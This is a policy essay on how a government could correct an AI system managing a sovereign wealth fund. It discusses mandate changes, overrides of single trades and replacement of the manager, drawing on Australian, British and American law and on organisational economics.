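# Intervening in a public fund run by an AI: changing the mandate, reversing a trade, replacing the manager

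## How public funds are kept at arm's length, and what an AI manager would change

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of shares, bonds and other assets that a state owns and invests for its citizens, often using oil revenue or budget surpluses. The largest, Norway's, holds more than $2 trillion. In many of these funds, the government decides the fund's purpose and how much risk it may take, and professional managers choose the investments. Under this arrangement, called the arm's-length principle, the government does not direct individual investments. No national fund is run by an AI today. A government that put an AI in charge of its fund would need ways to correct it, and the arm's-length principle is the obvious place to look for them.

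Suppose a public fund with $1 trillion in assets has an AI manager, meaning an AI system that makes investment decisions without a person approving each one. The fund owns 30% of Company A, a stake worth $30 billion. One morning the AI manager begins to sell $3 billion of those shares. The industry minister wants the sale stopped because Company A is a large employer and it looks as if the state has lost confidence in the company.

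The government could respond in three ways. It could change the fund's rules, such as how much risk the fund may take, and let the system apply the new rules to Company A. Someone with the authority could stop this one sale or have the fund buy the shares back. Or the board could replace the system with another manager.

Time matters to all three. Investors trade about $300 million of Company A's shares a day, so the $3 billion sale equals ten days of trading. A seller who wants to avoid pushing the price down might sell only a tenth of that amount, $30 million, each day, and would then need 100 trading days, or about five months. The share price has a daily volatility of 2%, so the value of the fund's holding rises or falls by about $600 million on an ordinary day. The minister will probably hear of the sale before it is finished. After 30 trading days, the fund would have sold $900 million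 of shares, and stopping the remaining $2.1 billion would be much easier than buying back those already sold.

### Owner, board and manager

The owner is the government or parliament on whose behalf the fund invests. The board answers to the owner for the fund, and in most designs it hires and dismisses the manager. The manager decides what to buy and sell. A written mandate links the three and sets an objective (such as a rate of return after inflation), a benchmark and constraints. The benchmark is a reference portfolio, typically a broad market index, against which the owner measures the manager's choices. The constraints are limits, such as a cap on risk, a ban on a class of companies, or a ceiling on how far returns may stray from the benchmark's.

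In Norway, the Ministry of Finance and the executive board of the central bank, Norges Bank, set the fund's benchmark and risk limits, and a unit of the bank invests within them. Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026) reports that technology shares had reached roughly 32% of the fund's equities by the middle of 2026, up from about 20% five years earlier. The fund's deputy chief executive, Trond Grande, called this concentration "a feature of the market, not a position we've taken". He has a point, because a manager who must stay close to an index holds what the index holds, and an owner who dislikes the result has to change the benchmark or the limits. In September the chief executive and the central bank governor publicly advised the ministry against caps on single companies or sectors, but the decision stayed with the ministry.

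Public funds differ in how much control their owners keep. According to an essay for the Hoover Institution, the board of Canada's pension fund appoints the management and sets investment policy, and politicians can change the governing law only with broad agreement between the provinces and the federal government. The state keeps more control in Norway, where parliament itself must adopt changes to the ethical exclusions, such as those a commission proposed in October 2026 (HotNews.ro, *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*).

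The 24 *Santiago Principles*, which the founding members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds wrote in 2008, are the nearest thing to a common standard. Under them, the owner sets the fund's objectives, appoints its governing body through clear procedures and oversees its operations, while the operational managers carry out the strategy independently. Funds adopt them voluntarily, and local law takes precedence.

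The owner may change the objective, pick another benchmark, tighten or loosen a limit, replace board members by the proper procedure, and demand reports and explanations. It may not tell the manager to keep or sell Company A, or to vote for its chairman. The difficult cases are rules that are worded generally but aimed at one company. Australia and Britain have each tried to define that boundary in law.

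The arm's-length principle protects savers from a government that would use their money to help friends or punish enemies. It also protects ministers, because lobbying them for a sale they have no power to order has little effect. In the United States in the 1930s, critics and many supporters of Social Security feared what the government might do with a large portfolio of company shares, and Congress avoided the problem by restricting the program's reserves to special Treasury securities. The Hoover essay uses this history to argue that public ownership of companies always raises the question of who votes the shares.

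### Votes, board seats and new capital

Arguments about arm's length usually concern trades, but a shareholder also makes other decisions about individual companies. With a 30% stake, those decisions can matter more than a trade.

If the holders of 70% of Company A's shares vote, the fund's 30% stake makes up 43% of the votes cast. The fund then needs only about one in eight of the other votes to carry a motion. Whoever decides how the fund votes comes close to choosing the company's directors, and through them its chief executive, its mergers and which of its plants stay open. Abstaining also affects the outcome, because it leaves the decision to the other shareholders. A board seat gives the fund more influence, because its nominee takes part in decisions that shareholders don't vote on.

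Suppose Company A raises new capital by issuing $10 billion of shares at the current price. If the fund buys none, its stake falls from 30% to about 27%. If it buys in proportion to its stake, it spends $3 billion and stays at 30%. If it buys the whole issue, its stake rises to about 36%. Either purchase could be an ordinary investment or a rescue of a failing employer, and the paperwork would look much the same. A law that forbids ministers to order purchases but doesn't cover votes, nominees or share issues would still let the minister in the example get most of what she wants.

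### How close AI has come to the decision

Norway's fund is the best-documented case. About half of its 700 employees write their own AI tools with Anthropic's language model Claude, mainly to gather information on the 7,000 companies in which the fund owns shares and to prepare for meetings and negotiations. On 24 March 2026, Geo News (2026) reported, the fund's head of machine learning, Stian Kirkeberg, said that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps on their own) would in time make limited decisions while people monitored them. The fund was not yet allowing this because the tools still made errors. It does already use AI to analyse when to trade and when to wait, which lowers costs. In the Company A example, AI would help with how to sell the $3 billion of shares after a person had decided to sell them.

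Little seems to have changed since. The fund was recruiting for its AI group in October 2026 and had 119 applicants, according to Digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026), but there is no public sign that agents have begun to make decisions. The pattern is similar elsewhere. The asset manager Invesco interviewed investors at 90 sovereign funds and 54 central banks for its 2026 study, and its *AI in Sovereign Investing* describes institutions that use AI for research and reporting but keep tighter control over the most sensitive steps. At an Abu Dhabi fund, AI writes the case against proposed deals and people check it before the investment committee decides, according to WAM's *Microsoft UAE, G42 explore human-led, agent-operated businesses at SIF 2026* (2026). WAM's account comes from an executive of the supplier, who did not name the fund.

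Kazakhstan has gone furthest in giving an AI a formal role in a public fund. In October 2025 its state fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as an independent director with voting rights. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), the system analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The prime minister chairs the board and an assistant to the president sits on it, so the case offers little evidence about keeping a fund at arm's length from government. SKAI also has only one vote, and voting on a board is very different from managing a portfolio.

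Researchers writing in 2026 mostly expect people to keep approving portfolio decisions. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) uses the term "autonomy depth" for how far a system can act without human approval. Gong considers "bounded autonomy" the most plausible arrangement for the near term, in which agents act as supervised co-pilots or execute within set limits, and people handle the exceptions. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not test it on any fund.

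*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a working system of 44 AI agents that forecast returns for 18 asset classes, build rival portfolios, criticise and vote on one another's proposals, and recommend one allocation. The agents work under an investment policy statement, a written policy similar to a public fund's mandate, which human managers of institutional money already follow. They may not buy assets outside a permitted list, and the portfolio's expected tracking error (how far its returns stray from the benchmark) may not exceed 6%. They may miss other targets if they explain why. In a March 2026 run, the system chose a portfolio with an expected volatility of 7.5%, below the policy's band of 8% to 12%, and flagged the departure in a memo for the investment committee.

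That committee still has to approve the result, so this is not yet an AI manager in the sense used here. Ang and colleagues warn that a committee may approve the memo without scrutiny, and suggest requiring the committee to record an answer to each flagged departure. All three are founders of firms in this field and so have an interest in the subject, but they present the run as an illustration and do not claim it produced better returns.

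Human involvement may also worsen investment performance. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) reports a stock-selection test in which adding human analysts to a group of AI agents lowered the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe investment per unit of volatility. For one type of portfolio, it fell from 3.44 to 1.03. Most fund trustees would rightly hesitate to rely heavily on this result, because ratios above 3 are far higher than large funds earn, and Ang and colleagues point out that language models have absorbed the market history on which researchers test them. The analysts also contributed judgements to the selection of stocks, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of someone who intervenes rarely, and only to stop a finished decision.

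### Why more governments may face the question

Several American proposals from 2026 would put large stakes in companies under public ownership. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half of the biggest AI companies' stock as a one-time tax. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, seven commissioners would control the fund. The president would nominate them from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would use the voting shares to block company decisions that they judged harmful to the public.

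Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund could not sell its shares or bail out AI companies. With sales ruled out, its main remaining decisions would concern votes and board seats. The American Action Forum, a critic of the bill, notes that the commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. With that many aims, a commissioner could justify almost any vote.

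The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, but the wider idea has more support. OpenAI has suggested a "public wealth fund", President Trump has talked of public stakes in AI companies, and about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June backed transferring half of the companies' stock. Meanwhile, separate federal agencies have already been investing without any fund. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion. No mandate separates politicians from the investments in these deals, so an arm's-length rule has nothing to apply to.

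None of this requires an AI manager. But if a fund heavily invested in AI companies ever used one, the model might vote on the directors of the company that supplied it.

### What changes when the manager is an AI system

No fund has tried this, so what follows is inferred from the evidence above. The first change would be in how a mandate takes effect. A human manager reads a new mandate, asks what the ministry meant, and adjusts over weeks. An AI manager can take the same text as a direct input and apply it the next time it runs, so the owner's wording, including any drafting mistakes, would affect the portfolio more directly. In the system that Ang and colleagues built, agents may depart from soft limits but not hard ones, so a public mandate would have to say which kind each limit is.

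An AI manager would also change how a fund's independence is protected. Norway's managers could write to the ministry and object. A human chief executive who receives an improper order can refuse it, leak it or resign, and ministers know this. An AI manager may decline some instructions, but it has no public standing and no post to resign from. How well it resists pressure depends on who can alter its instructions, code and underlying model. An official with that access could cause the sale of Company A without ordering anyone to sell. Ang and colleagues let one of their agents rewrite parts of the system's prompts and code, but they require human approval for larger changes and bar it from changing the policy statement. A public fund would need at least these limits, and would need to apply them to people too.

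The danger throughout is capture, which means using a public power for a private, partisan or foreign interest instead of for the fund's beneficiaries. The minister may sincerely fear for jobs, or Company A's chairman may be paying for her campaign, and her request would read the same either way. The powers to intervene therefore need a set order and their own conditions, and together they form an intervention ladder with three steps.

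1. Change the mandate. The owner rewrites the objective, the benchmark or a constraint for the whole fund. This fits the arm's-length principle best, and it is slow where holdings are large: a new rule that pushed the fund out of Company A altogether would take about 1,000 trading days, or four years, at $30 million a day.
2. Override a trade. The owner or its delegate blocks, changes or reverses one decision. A block would stop the $2.1 billion of sales still to come. A reversal would send the fund back into the market for the $900 million already sold. Either one is a direction about a single investment, which the arm's-length principle forbids, so a fund that allows it needs a stated exception.
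3. Replace the manager. The board withdraws the AI system and appoints another system or a human team. This reaches all $1 trillion, and it may not save the minister's shares, because a successor working under the same mandate may also decide to sell Company A.

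## Telling a mandate change from an order about one investment

The minister who wants the fund to keep Company A can propose a rule instead of ordering the fund to keep it. The rule could forbid the fund to reduce its stake in any company that employs more than 40,000 people in the country. It names no company and looks like an ordinary part of a mandate. But if Company A is the only employer of that size in the portfolio, the rule blocks the sale just as an order would. This is a disguised order, meaning a rule with general wording that in effect dictates one investment.

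Legislators and judges had to tell mandate changes from orders about one investment long before anyone considered an AI manager. Australia, Britain and the United States distinguish the two differently, and each approach has gaps.

### Australia's ban on directing a particular investment

The Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC) invests Australian public money in renewable energy and energy efficiency. Two ministers oversee it, and four sections of the *Clean Energy Finance Corporation Act 2012* set out what they may tell its board.

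Under section 64, ministers give the board written directions that together form its mandate. These may cover risk and return, the types of financial instrument, the split between classes of technology, and which "technologies, projects and businesses" are eligible. Section 65 bars any direction whose purpose or likely effect is to require the board, directly or indirectly, to make or not make a particular investment. It also bars directions that contradict the Act's object, which in 2015 was to increase the flow of finance into clean energy. Section 66 requires ministers to send the board a draft, invite a reply and consider it, and to table that reply in both houses if they go ahead. Under section 67, the board must take all reasonable steps to comply and must report any failure. Ministers can then demand an explanation or a specified remedy, but a trade that broke the mandate remains valid.

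The words about effect are the most valuable part of section 65, because a critic can show what a rule does more easily than what a minister intended. The CEFC's guide, *Legislative and government information*, describes the limit only in terms of purpose, so a drafter who copied it would leave out the words about effect.

Sections 64 and 65 are also in tension. Section 64 lets ministers decide which technologies are eligible, and every exclusion prevents some particular investments. If section 65 forbade all such effects, ministers could not exclude any technology, so "a particular investment" must mean something narrower than any deal within an excluded class. The Act does not specify how small a class must be before excluding it counts as blocking a particular investment.

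Section 67 leaves a second gap. The ban in section 65 applies only to mandate directions, and a notice to remedy a breach is a different kind of direction. Ministers could set a limit that the fund was bound to exceed, then use a notice to specify which holding the board must sell, without first consulting the board on the notice. A court might well strike down such an obvious trick, but a drafter can close the gap by extending the ban to every power that ministers hold over the fund.

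### The draft mandate of 2015

In 2015 the government wanted to abolish the corporation, but the Senate had twice stopped it. On 24 June the treasurer, Joe Hockey, and the finance minister, Mathias Cormann, sent the board a draft mandate. The disputed line, quoted in pv magazine's *Australian government prohibits funding of rooftop solar by green bank*, excluded "mature and established clean energy technologies", including existing wind technology and household and small-scale solar.

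Wind accounted for $259 million of the corporation's portfolio, according to figures the CEFC (2015) published that July. The corporation's total commitments were about $1.4 billion. But a ban would have stopped few new wind deals. Banking Day's *CEFC investment mandate narrowed* reported that the corporation had invested in only two wind projects in the 2013/14 financial year and in none for more than a year.

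The Conversation's *The government should keep its hands off clean energy finance* argued that the draft was probably unlawful because ministers may not forbid investments that the Act allows, and because excluding wind contradicted the Act's object. The first argument is too broad, since section 64 lets ministers give directions about which technologies are eligible. The second is stronger, but ministers could have answered that money moved from wind farms to newer technologies still goes to clean energy. The draft never became a direction, so no court had to rule on either argument.

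In a statement of 13 July, the CEFC (2015) announced that it was taking advice, would reply to the draft through the section 66 procedure and would go on investing as before. Ministers extended the consultation several times at the board's request. According to the Australian Senate's *Answers to questions on notice* (2015), the board's chair, Jillian Broadbent, later told senators that the draft had stalled over its "workability". The draft lapsed when Malcolm Turnbull became prime minister and the old ministry ended.

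The new ministers sent a different draft on 30 November. Broadbent (2015) replied the next day that the approach was appropriate and left the board some flexibility, though she still thought the target return hard to reach. The ministers signed the direction on 3 December. The Australian Government's *Clean Energy Finance Corporation Investment Mandate Direction 2015 (No.2)* replaced the ban with a duty to "include a focus on" emerging technologies such as large-scale solar, storage and offshore wind, and did not require the fund to sell anything. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2015) explains that the direction favoured offshore wind because commercial lenders could often finance mature technologies such as onshore wind.

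Consultation probably helped to turn a ban into a preference, but the change of prime minister may have done more. Ministers have to table the board's reply only when they issue the direction, so parliament received Broadbent's friendly letter of December. The board's objections to the June draft, which were more useful, stayed confidential, and the public learned of that draft from a newspaper. Parliament also could not have voted down the final mandate, because these directions are exempt from its usual power to disallow such instruments.

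### Britain: how a fund decides and what it holds

Councils in England and Wales run pension funds for their employees. In 2016 the secretary of state issued guidance saying it was inappropriate to use pension policies for boycotts, divestment or sanctions against foreign nations and the British defence industry, except where the government had imposed formal restrictions. The secretary of state also told funds not to pursue policies contrary to British foreign or defence policy. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign, a pressure group, challenged both passages. It won in the High Court, lost in the Court of Appeal, and won in the Supreme Court by three votes to two (*R (on the application of Palestine Solidarity Campaign Ltd and another)*, 2020).

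Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, asked what Parliament had empowered the minister to do. The statute spoke of guidance on the "administration" and "management" of the scheme, and the regulations required each fund to state how it took non-financial considerations into account. He concluded that the minister could direct how funds approach investment decisions based on such considerations. That included requiring two tests that nobody disputed, which were whether a decision risks significant financial harm and whether there is good reason to think that members would support it. The minister could not forbid a decision that met both tests on the ground that it ran against government policy.

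The two dissenting judges, Lady Arden and Lord Sales, thought the power reached beyond procedure. They argued that people might identify the funds with the British state, so a boycott could damage foreign policy, which is the government's responsibility.

This line is stricter than the Australian one. Applied to a sovereign fund, it would stop the owner from excluding coal companies in general, which most owners regard as an ordinary part of a mandate. It also rests partly on Lord Wilson's point that pension contributions are the employees' money and that the councils act much like trustees, which does not apply to a sovereign fund. Where the state owns the money, the dissenters' argument has more force. A drafter can still use the distinction in rules on trading. The owner may set the manager's procedure for large sales and require it to weigh liquidity or jobs, but may not dictate the decision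 about one company.

The victory did not last long. Parallel Parliament's *Consideration of Bill, as amended in the Public Bill Committee* (2022) records the Commons debate on a new clause that would give the government the power it had lacked. The clause became section 100 of the UK Parliament's *Public Service Pensions and Judicial Offices Act 2022*, which allows "guidance or directions on investment decisions" where those decisions are not proper in light of foreign and defence policy. A minister promised that the usual safeguards would apply, including consulting the fund concerned and considering the evidence, according to the LGPS Scheme Advisory Board's *Boycotts Divestment and Sanctions*. Osborne Clarke's *Public sector pensions* (2026) reports that, four years later, ministers had still not clarified the position and the advisory board told funds to keep following their existing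 policies.

So a limit that judges find in a statute protects a fund until a government with a majority amends the statute. Political resistance can also protect a fund. In a February 2026 letter (UK Parliament, 2026), the government explained that a new pensions bill had at first let ministers direct the funds' shared asset managers to make specific investments. The government dropped that power in the Commons and kept one over the "manner" in which those managers work, which is close to Lord Wilson's distinction.

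### Chadha and the single-house veto

American administrative law draws a similar line, and the leading case is *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa. The immigration authorities suspended his deportation, as the law allowed, but the House of Representatives cancelled the suspension by resolution. The Supreme Court struck down the provision that let one house do this. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the resolution changed Chadha's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which both houses must pass and present to the president.

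Congress could still amend the deportation rules for everyone. It could even have passed a law about Chadha alone, if both houses and the president had agreed. The majority objected to the House acting alone, so the ruling lets Congress single someone out, but only through the slower, public process of passing a law. Justice Powell, who agreed with the result for a different reason, came closer to the arm's-length principle. He objected that the House had decided one person's case, which is a court's job.

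For a fund, the equivalent shortcut would be a clause letting one house or a committee veto the sale of Company A. In the United States, it would probably be invalid if the fund were a federal agency. Elsewhere, a drafter could get a similar result by requiring a full act of parliament for any measure about one company.

### A test for disguised orders

None of these laws gives a way to measure a rule, but section 65 suggests what to check, because it refers to both effect and purpose. The questions about effect are how many holdings the rule changes, how much money it moves, and what share of that money is in one company. The questions about purpose are whether the rule followed a dispute about one company and whether the owner would adopt it if the companies' names were hidden.

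The money moved is the sum of the differences between what the fund would hold in each company under the old mandate and under the new one. In the running example, the AI manager has sold $900 million of Company A and still holds $29.1 billion. Under the existing mandate, it would keep selling until it held $27 billion. The minister's jobs rule freezes the holding at $29.1 billion, so the rule moves $2.1 billion, all of it in Company A.

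| Rule | Holdings changed | Money moved | Largest share in one company | Origin | Adopted with names hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts to stakes in firms with over 40,000 domestic workers | 1 | $2.1 billion | 100% | A week after the minister complained about the sale | Unlikely |
| No stake above 25% of any company | 1 | $2 billion | 100% | A review that began a year before the sale | Likely |
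| No firms with over 30% of revenue from coal | 40 | $20 billion | 2.5% | Public consultation | Depends on the owner's view of coal |

The jobs rule does badly on every question. With names hidden, it would require the fund to keep a 30% stake in one company whatever the manager thought of the investment, which few trustees would want.

The ownership cap also affects only Company A, and it moves almost the same sum in the opposite direction, since the fund would have to cut its holding to $25 billion. But trustees who had never heard of Company A could see the reason for the cap, because a 30% stake is slow to sell and gives the fund great influence over the company. Affecting only one company is therefore a reason to look harder at a rule, but proves nothing by itself. The date matters just as much. If the same cap appeared a week after Company A's chairman endorsed the opposition, its purpose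 would be much more doubtful, even though the wording would be just as sensible.

The coal rule is clearly not an order about one investment. It affects forty firms at about $500 million each, and Company A isn't one of them. It may still be a poor policy.

The test gives much the same result for the Australian draft of 2015, which covered whole technologies and came out of a dispute about wind power and the corporation's existence, not about one company. If the draft was unlawful, the stronger argument rests on the Act's object. The case also shows two ways to misapply the test. In a market with two wind deals a year, a ban on wind investments can amount to a ban on two known projects, so the count should include deals in preparation as well as current holdings. Press coverage can also mislead about timing. In mid-July, pv magazine reported that the corporation had "only days ago" announced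 $100 million for a solar leasing scheme, which made the ban look like a response. But the draft went to the board on 24 June, so it seems to have come first.

The question about hidden names is the hardest to apply, because anyone who knows the fund will recognise a $30 billion stake. A panel from outside the country could judge the rule from percentages alone. A simpler method is to ask whether the minister would support the jobs rule if it protected a company in a rival's constituency.

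A statute could turn the four questions into a presumption. If more than half of the money that a rule moves is in one company, the law would treat the rule as a disguised order unless the owner can show that the proposal predates the dispute, or that a panel that didn't know the companies' names would adopt it. The one-half threshold is a judgement, and a fund with a few very large holdings might need a higher one.

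### Tuning a rule by simulation

Ministers could always guess at a rule's effects, but they couldn't test dozens of versions on a human manager without the manager noticing. Norway's ministry, for example, can't learn how its fund's staff would respond to a new limit without asking them, and they might object in public, as they did to caps on single companies.

An official with a copy of an AI manager could enter a new wording of the mandate, run it on the current portfolio, and see within hours what the fund would buy and sell. The official could then change a threshold and try again. Nobody has seen this happen, but it would be a small step, because someone could already rerun Ang and colleagues' system with a different policy statement.

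The jobs rule shows how tuning works. At a threshold of 40,000 workers, it covers one company, and any journalist would notice. Suppose that lowering the threshold to 10,000 brings the total to forty firms, so that the rule looks like an employment policy. Because the rule only forbids sales, it still changes just one holding if the AI manager had no plans to sell any of the other 39, and it affects $2.1 billion in Company A. The test therefore has to count the holdings where the fund would act differently, rather than the firms the rule covers.

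A determined drafter could get around that as well. Suppose the law presumes a disguised order when one company accounts for more than a quarter of the money moved. To hide $2.1 billion in Company A, the drafter needs a rule that moves at least $8.4 billion in total, including $6.3 billion in other companies. A search through a few thousand wordings might find such a rule. The fund's beneficiaries would pay for it, because the manager would have to make or cancel $6.3 billion of other trades for no reason of its own. A published threshold thus makes disguise more expensive and easier to notice, but it also gives the drafter an exact target.

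Limiting how often ministers may use a power helps separate mandate changes from orders about one investment. A useful model is the British government's power to set targets for the assets that workplace pension funds hold. Burness Paull's *Pension Schemes Bill receives Royal Assent* reports that ministers can use it only once and not before 2028, and that it expires if unused by the end of 2032. A minister who can use a power only once can't keep adjusting a rule as the manager's plans change.

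### Publishing the simulated trades

The same simulations that would let an owner tune a mandate to affect one investment could also reveal the tuning. The law could require the owner to publish a simulation with every draft mandate. An independent auditor would run the AI manager under the old and new texts, using the same data, and report how many holdings change, how much money moves and how much of it is in the most affected company. Section 65 already forbids directions with a "likely" effect on a particular investment, and a simulation is a way to check for one. In 2015 Australian officials judged the impact of the December mandate to be minor and required no impact statement, but with an AI manager they could have attached figures to that judgment.

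The owner should publish its reasons too. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes how American courts oversee expert agencies whose decisions they can't fully judge. They check that an agency gave its real reasons at the time, considered the whole record, and gave the public notice and a chance to comment. Caputo proposes similar checks for decisions by AI systems, and they suit ministers who write rules for an AI equally well. The Australian mandate was signed three days after the draft of 30 November, which was too soon for outsiders to test anything. A notice period of 30 trading days would be long enough. The AI manager would sell another $900 million of Company A in that time, but this is acceptable because a rule worth having for the whole fund should still be worth having six weeks later.

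Publication would be expensive for the fund, because the auditor can't show that the jobs rule changes a sale without revealing that the manager planned to sell. Traders would sell first, and each 1% fall in the share price would take about $290 million off the fund's remaining holding, even if the minister then withdrew the rule. The auditor could reduce the loss by publishing a run on the previous quarter's portfolio at once and keeping the run on current data sealed until the trades were finished. The older run might miss the sale that prompted the rule, so a parliamentary committee should see the sealed run before the rule takes effect.

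AI systems built on language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor should run the simulation several times and report the range. A drafter might also write a rule that affects Company A only later, for instance when its workforce passes a threshold. To catch this, the auditor would have to test the rule under several plausible market conditions, and again after adoption. The CEFC already has to publish a quarterly summary of its new investments, and an AI-run fund could publish one too, with a line for each trade that a recent rule had changed.

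The best evidence of a mandate change's purpose would be the drafter's own trials of its wording. If the system records every simulation that officials run, and the ministry tried 400 wordings before it chose the one that kept Company A in the fund, an auditor can see what the ministry was looking for. But officials could run the trials elsewhere. If the fund's manager relies on a commercial model, a ministry could rent the same model, give it the fund's published holdings and roughly reproduce the manager's behaviour without leaving a trace in the fund's records. The auditor would then have to fall back on the date of the first draft and on who from Company A had met the minister before it.

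## What a power to override single decisions gains and costs

A minister who wants to keep Company A in the fund could ask parliament for an open power to stop the sale instead of hiding the order inside a rule. This power, the override, is the second step of the intervention ladder. Some of her reasons might be good. The AI manager may have misread the company's accounts, or a software update may have changed how it weighs news. A drafter can leave the power out, allow it in rare cases, or require a person to approve every trade.

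### Three rules a drafter could choose

The simplest rule lets the owner change only the mandate. Section 65 of the Australian act comes close to this. Like any arm's-length rule, it shields ministers from lobbying, and it also pushes the owner towards general corrections. If the AI manager undervalues large employers, a better mandate fixes the fault for every company, while an override for one company leaves it in place for the others. An owner who expects to be tempted may prefer not to have the power to override at all. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens.

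An owner who cannot reverse single trades has to accept some bad ones. If the AI manager were selling Company A because of a misplaced decimal point, the owner could only rewrite a rule for the whole fund or dismiss the manager, and either step would be far more drastic than the mistake warrants.

A rare override, which the owner must record and explain in public, deals with the obvious mistakes that automated systems sometimes make. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for a penny, causing many small sellers losses of up to £100,000. An order to sell all $3 billion of Company A shares in one afternoon would be just as easy to spot. Supporters of the override can also argue that an open power makes hidden interference less attractive. A minister with no lawful way to stop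 an obviously mistaken sale has a reason to adjust a rule until it blocks the sale, which is harder to detect than a signed order.

The most cautious rule requires a person to approve every decision. It respects the arm's-length principle as long as the approver works for the fund and not for the minister, and it is close to how large funds use AI now. AI managers have no track record, which is a good reason to stop errors before any money moves and to have a named person answer for each trade. Under this rule, the AI system would advise the fund rather than manage it.

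A fund could have enough staff to approve every trade. If the system proposed 1,000 trades a day and each took ten minutes to check, checking them would take about 170 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. Norway's fund employs 700. But ten minutes is enough to notice a misplaced decimal point and far too little to judge whether a company is worth holding. At two hours per trade, the fund would need 250 people to do the checking.

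### Why an owner can't simply intervene when it helps

An owner who rarely overrides the manager, and only when that improves the result, would seem to do at least as well as an owner who can change only the mandate. Williamson made the same argument about companies and then asked why it fails.

Williamson asked why one large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. A manufacturer could buy its supplier, let it carry on as before, and interfere only where doing so brought a net gain. He calls this selective intervention. If it worked, every merger would be at least harmless, and firms could grow without limit. Firm size plainly is limited, so the promise to interfere only when it helps must fail somehow.

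*Another Cost of Selective Intervention* (Klein, 2006) summarises the problem as one of credibility. Project managers don't believe the promise, so they protect their own returns in ways that reduce the firm's value. Williamson works through the case of a supplier's former owner who stays on to run the business for a share of its net revenue. He no longer owns the machines, so he runs them hard and skips the maintenance. Head office now controls the accounts, so it can reduce his income by cutting the price at which his division sells to the rest of the firm, or by charging the division more costs. Once both sides expect this, the firm puts him on a salary, and the division is run with less drive than it was as an independent business.

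*Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (2006) traces both problems to the incentives of people in the merged firm. An AI manager has no share of revenue to protect and no reason to neglect equipment it doesn't own, so both problems largely disappear. They could return if the company that supplies the system earns a fee that depends on the fund's returns, because its staff would then worry about overrides as much as any human manager would.

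Williamson's other reasons concern the people at the top, and they apply just as well when the fund's manager is an AI. He describes a "propensity to manage", in which well-meaning managers overestimate their ability to handle complex problems and some managers also use the organisation's resources for their own goals. The minister's wish to keep Company A could come from either tendency.

He also describes how firms keep divisions that are no longer profitable. Managers who don't want to abolish their own jobs urge the firm to decide on each replacement of worn equipment separately, and each replacement looks sensible on its own. A minister could preserve a bad investment in Company A in the same way, by asking every quarter for one more short delay.

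Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, start from the fact that a boss can't sign away her right to overturn a subordinate's decisions. She can only promise not to use it, and she will keep that promise only while doing so is in her own interest. In the simplest version, she compares what she would gain by overruling today with what she would lose once her staff stopped trusting her. If their trust is worth $10 million a year to her and she expects to stay for three more years, she will break the promise for any gain above $30 million.

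An AI manager works just as well the day after an override as the day before, which removes one drawback of overruling. It also removes the penalty that discourages a boss from breaking her promises, so an owner's promise to rarely override the manager deserves less trust when the manager is an AI than when it is a person. Something else has to restrain the owner. For a public fund, that can be a statute that gives the minister no power to override or attaches conditions to it, whereas a boss inside a firm can usually overrule her staff without any court stopping her.

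### Who knows enough to overrule

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over the decision. A boss who has formal authority but knows little about a proposal does best to approve it, because any alternative she picked might be worse, and this gives her subordinate real authority.

Their model shows what she gains and loses by keeping the right to decide. Let p be the chance that the boss finds out which project is best, and q the chance that the subordinate finds out what the projects are worth. Her best project is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth a × B on average, where a is a number up to 1 that measures how far their interests agree. If she keeps the right to decide, she picks her own project when she is informed and otherwise accepts his. Before the cost of her research,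 her expected gain is

pB + (1 − p)qaB.

The subordinate gets his favourite project only when the boss is uninformed, so his reward for doing research is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that she is informed. He therefore does less research the more likely she is to be informed. Giving him the right to decide restores his effort, but she loses control over the choice. This is the model's main argument for a boss to give up her power to overrule.

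An AI manager's q doesn't fall when the owner overrules it. If the owner gives up the power to override, the manager's choice stands whenever the manager is informed, and the owner's suggestion counts only when the manager is not, which gives her qaB + (1 − q)pB. Subtracting this from the first formula shows that keeping the power is worth pq(1 − a)B, which is never negative, so on these assumptions the owner of an AI-run fund should always keep it. The gain can be small, though. If the owner is informed 30% of the time and the AI manager 90% of the time, and their interests agree at 0.95, the power adds $13.5 million to a decision worth $1 billion.

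The result depends on two assumptions that a public fund can't rely on. The model assumes that the boss either learns everything about the projects or knows that she has learned nothing, but a minister can be confident and wrong. It also treats the boss's gain as the one that matters, but a minister's gain from saving Company A may include votes in the town where it has its factory. The formula doesn't account for the damage that a biased or mistaken owner's override can do to the beneficiaries.

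The information gap may also widen. Aghion and Tirole list conditions under which subordinates gain real authority, including an overloaded boss and decisions too urgent to investigate. Both would be normal at a fund that owns shares in thousands of companies and trades them daily. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that governments can delegate to expert bodies only because they can still monitor and assess them, and that this stops working once an AI system far surpasses its overseers. Rost is writing about superintelligent systems, a more extreme case than a portfolio manager.

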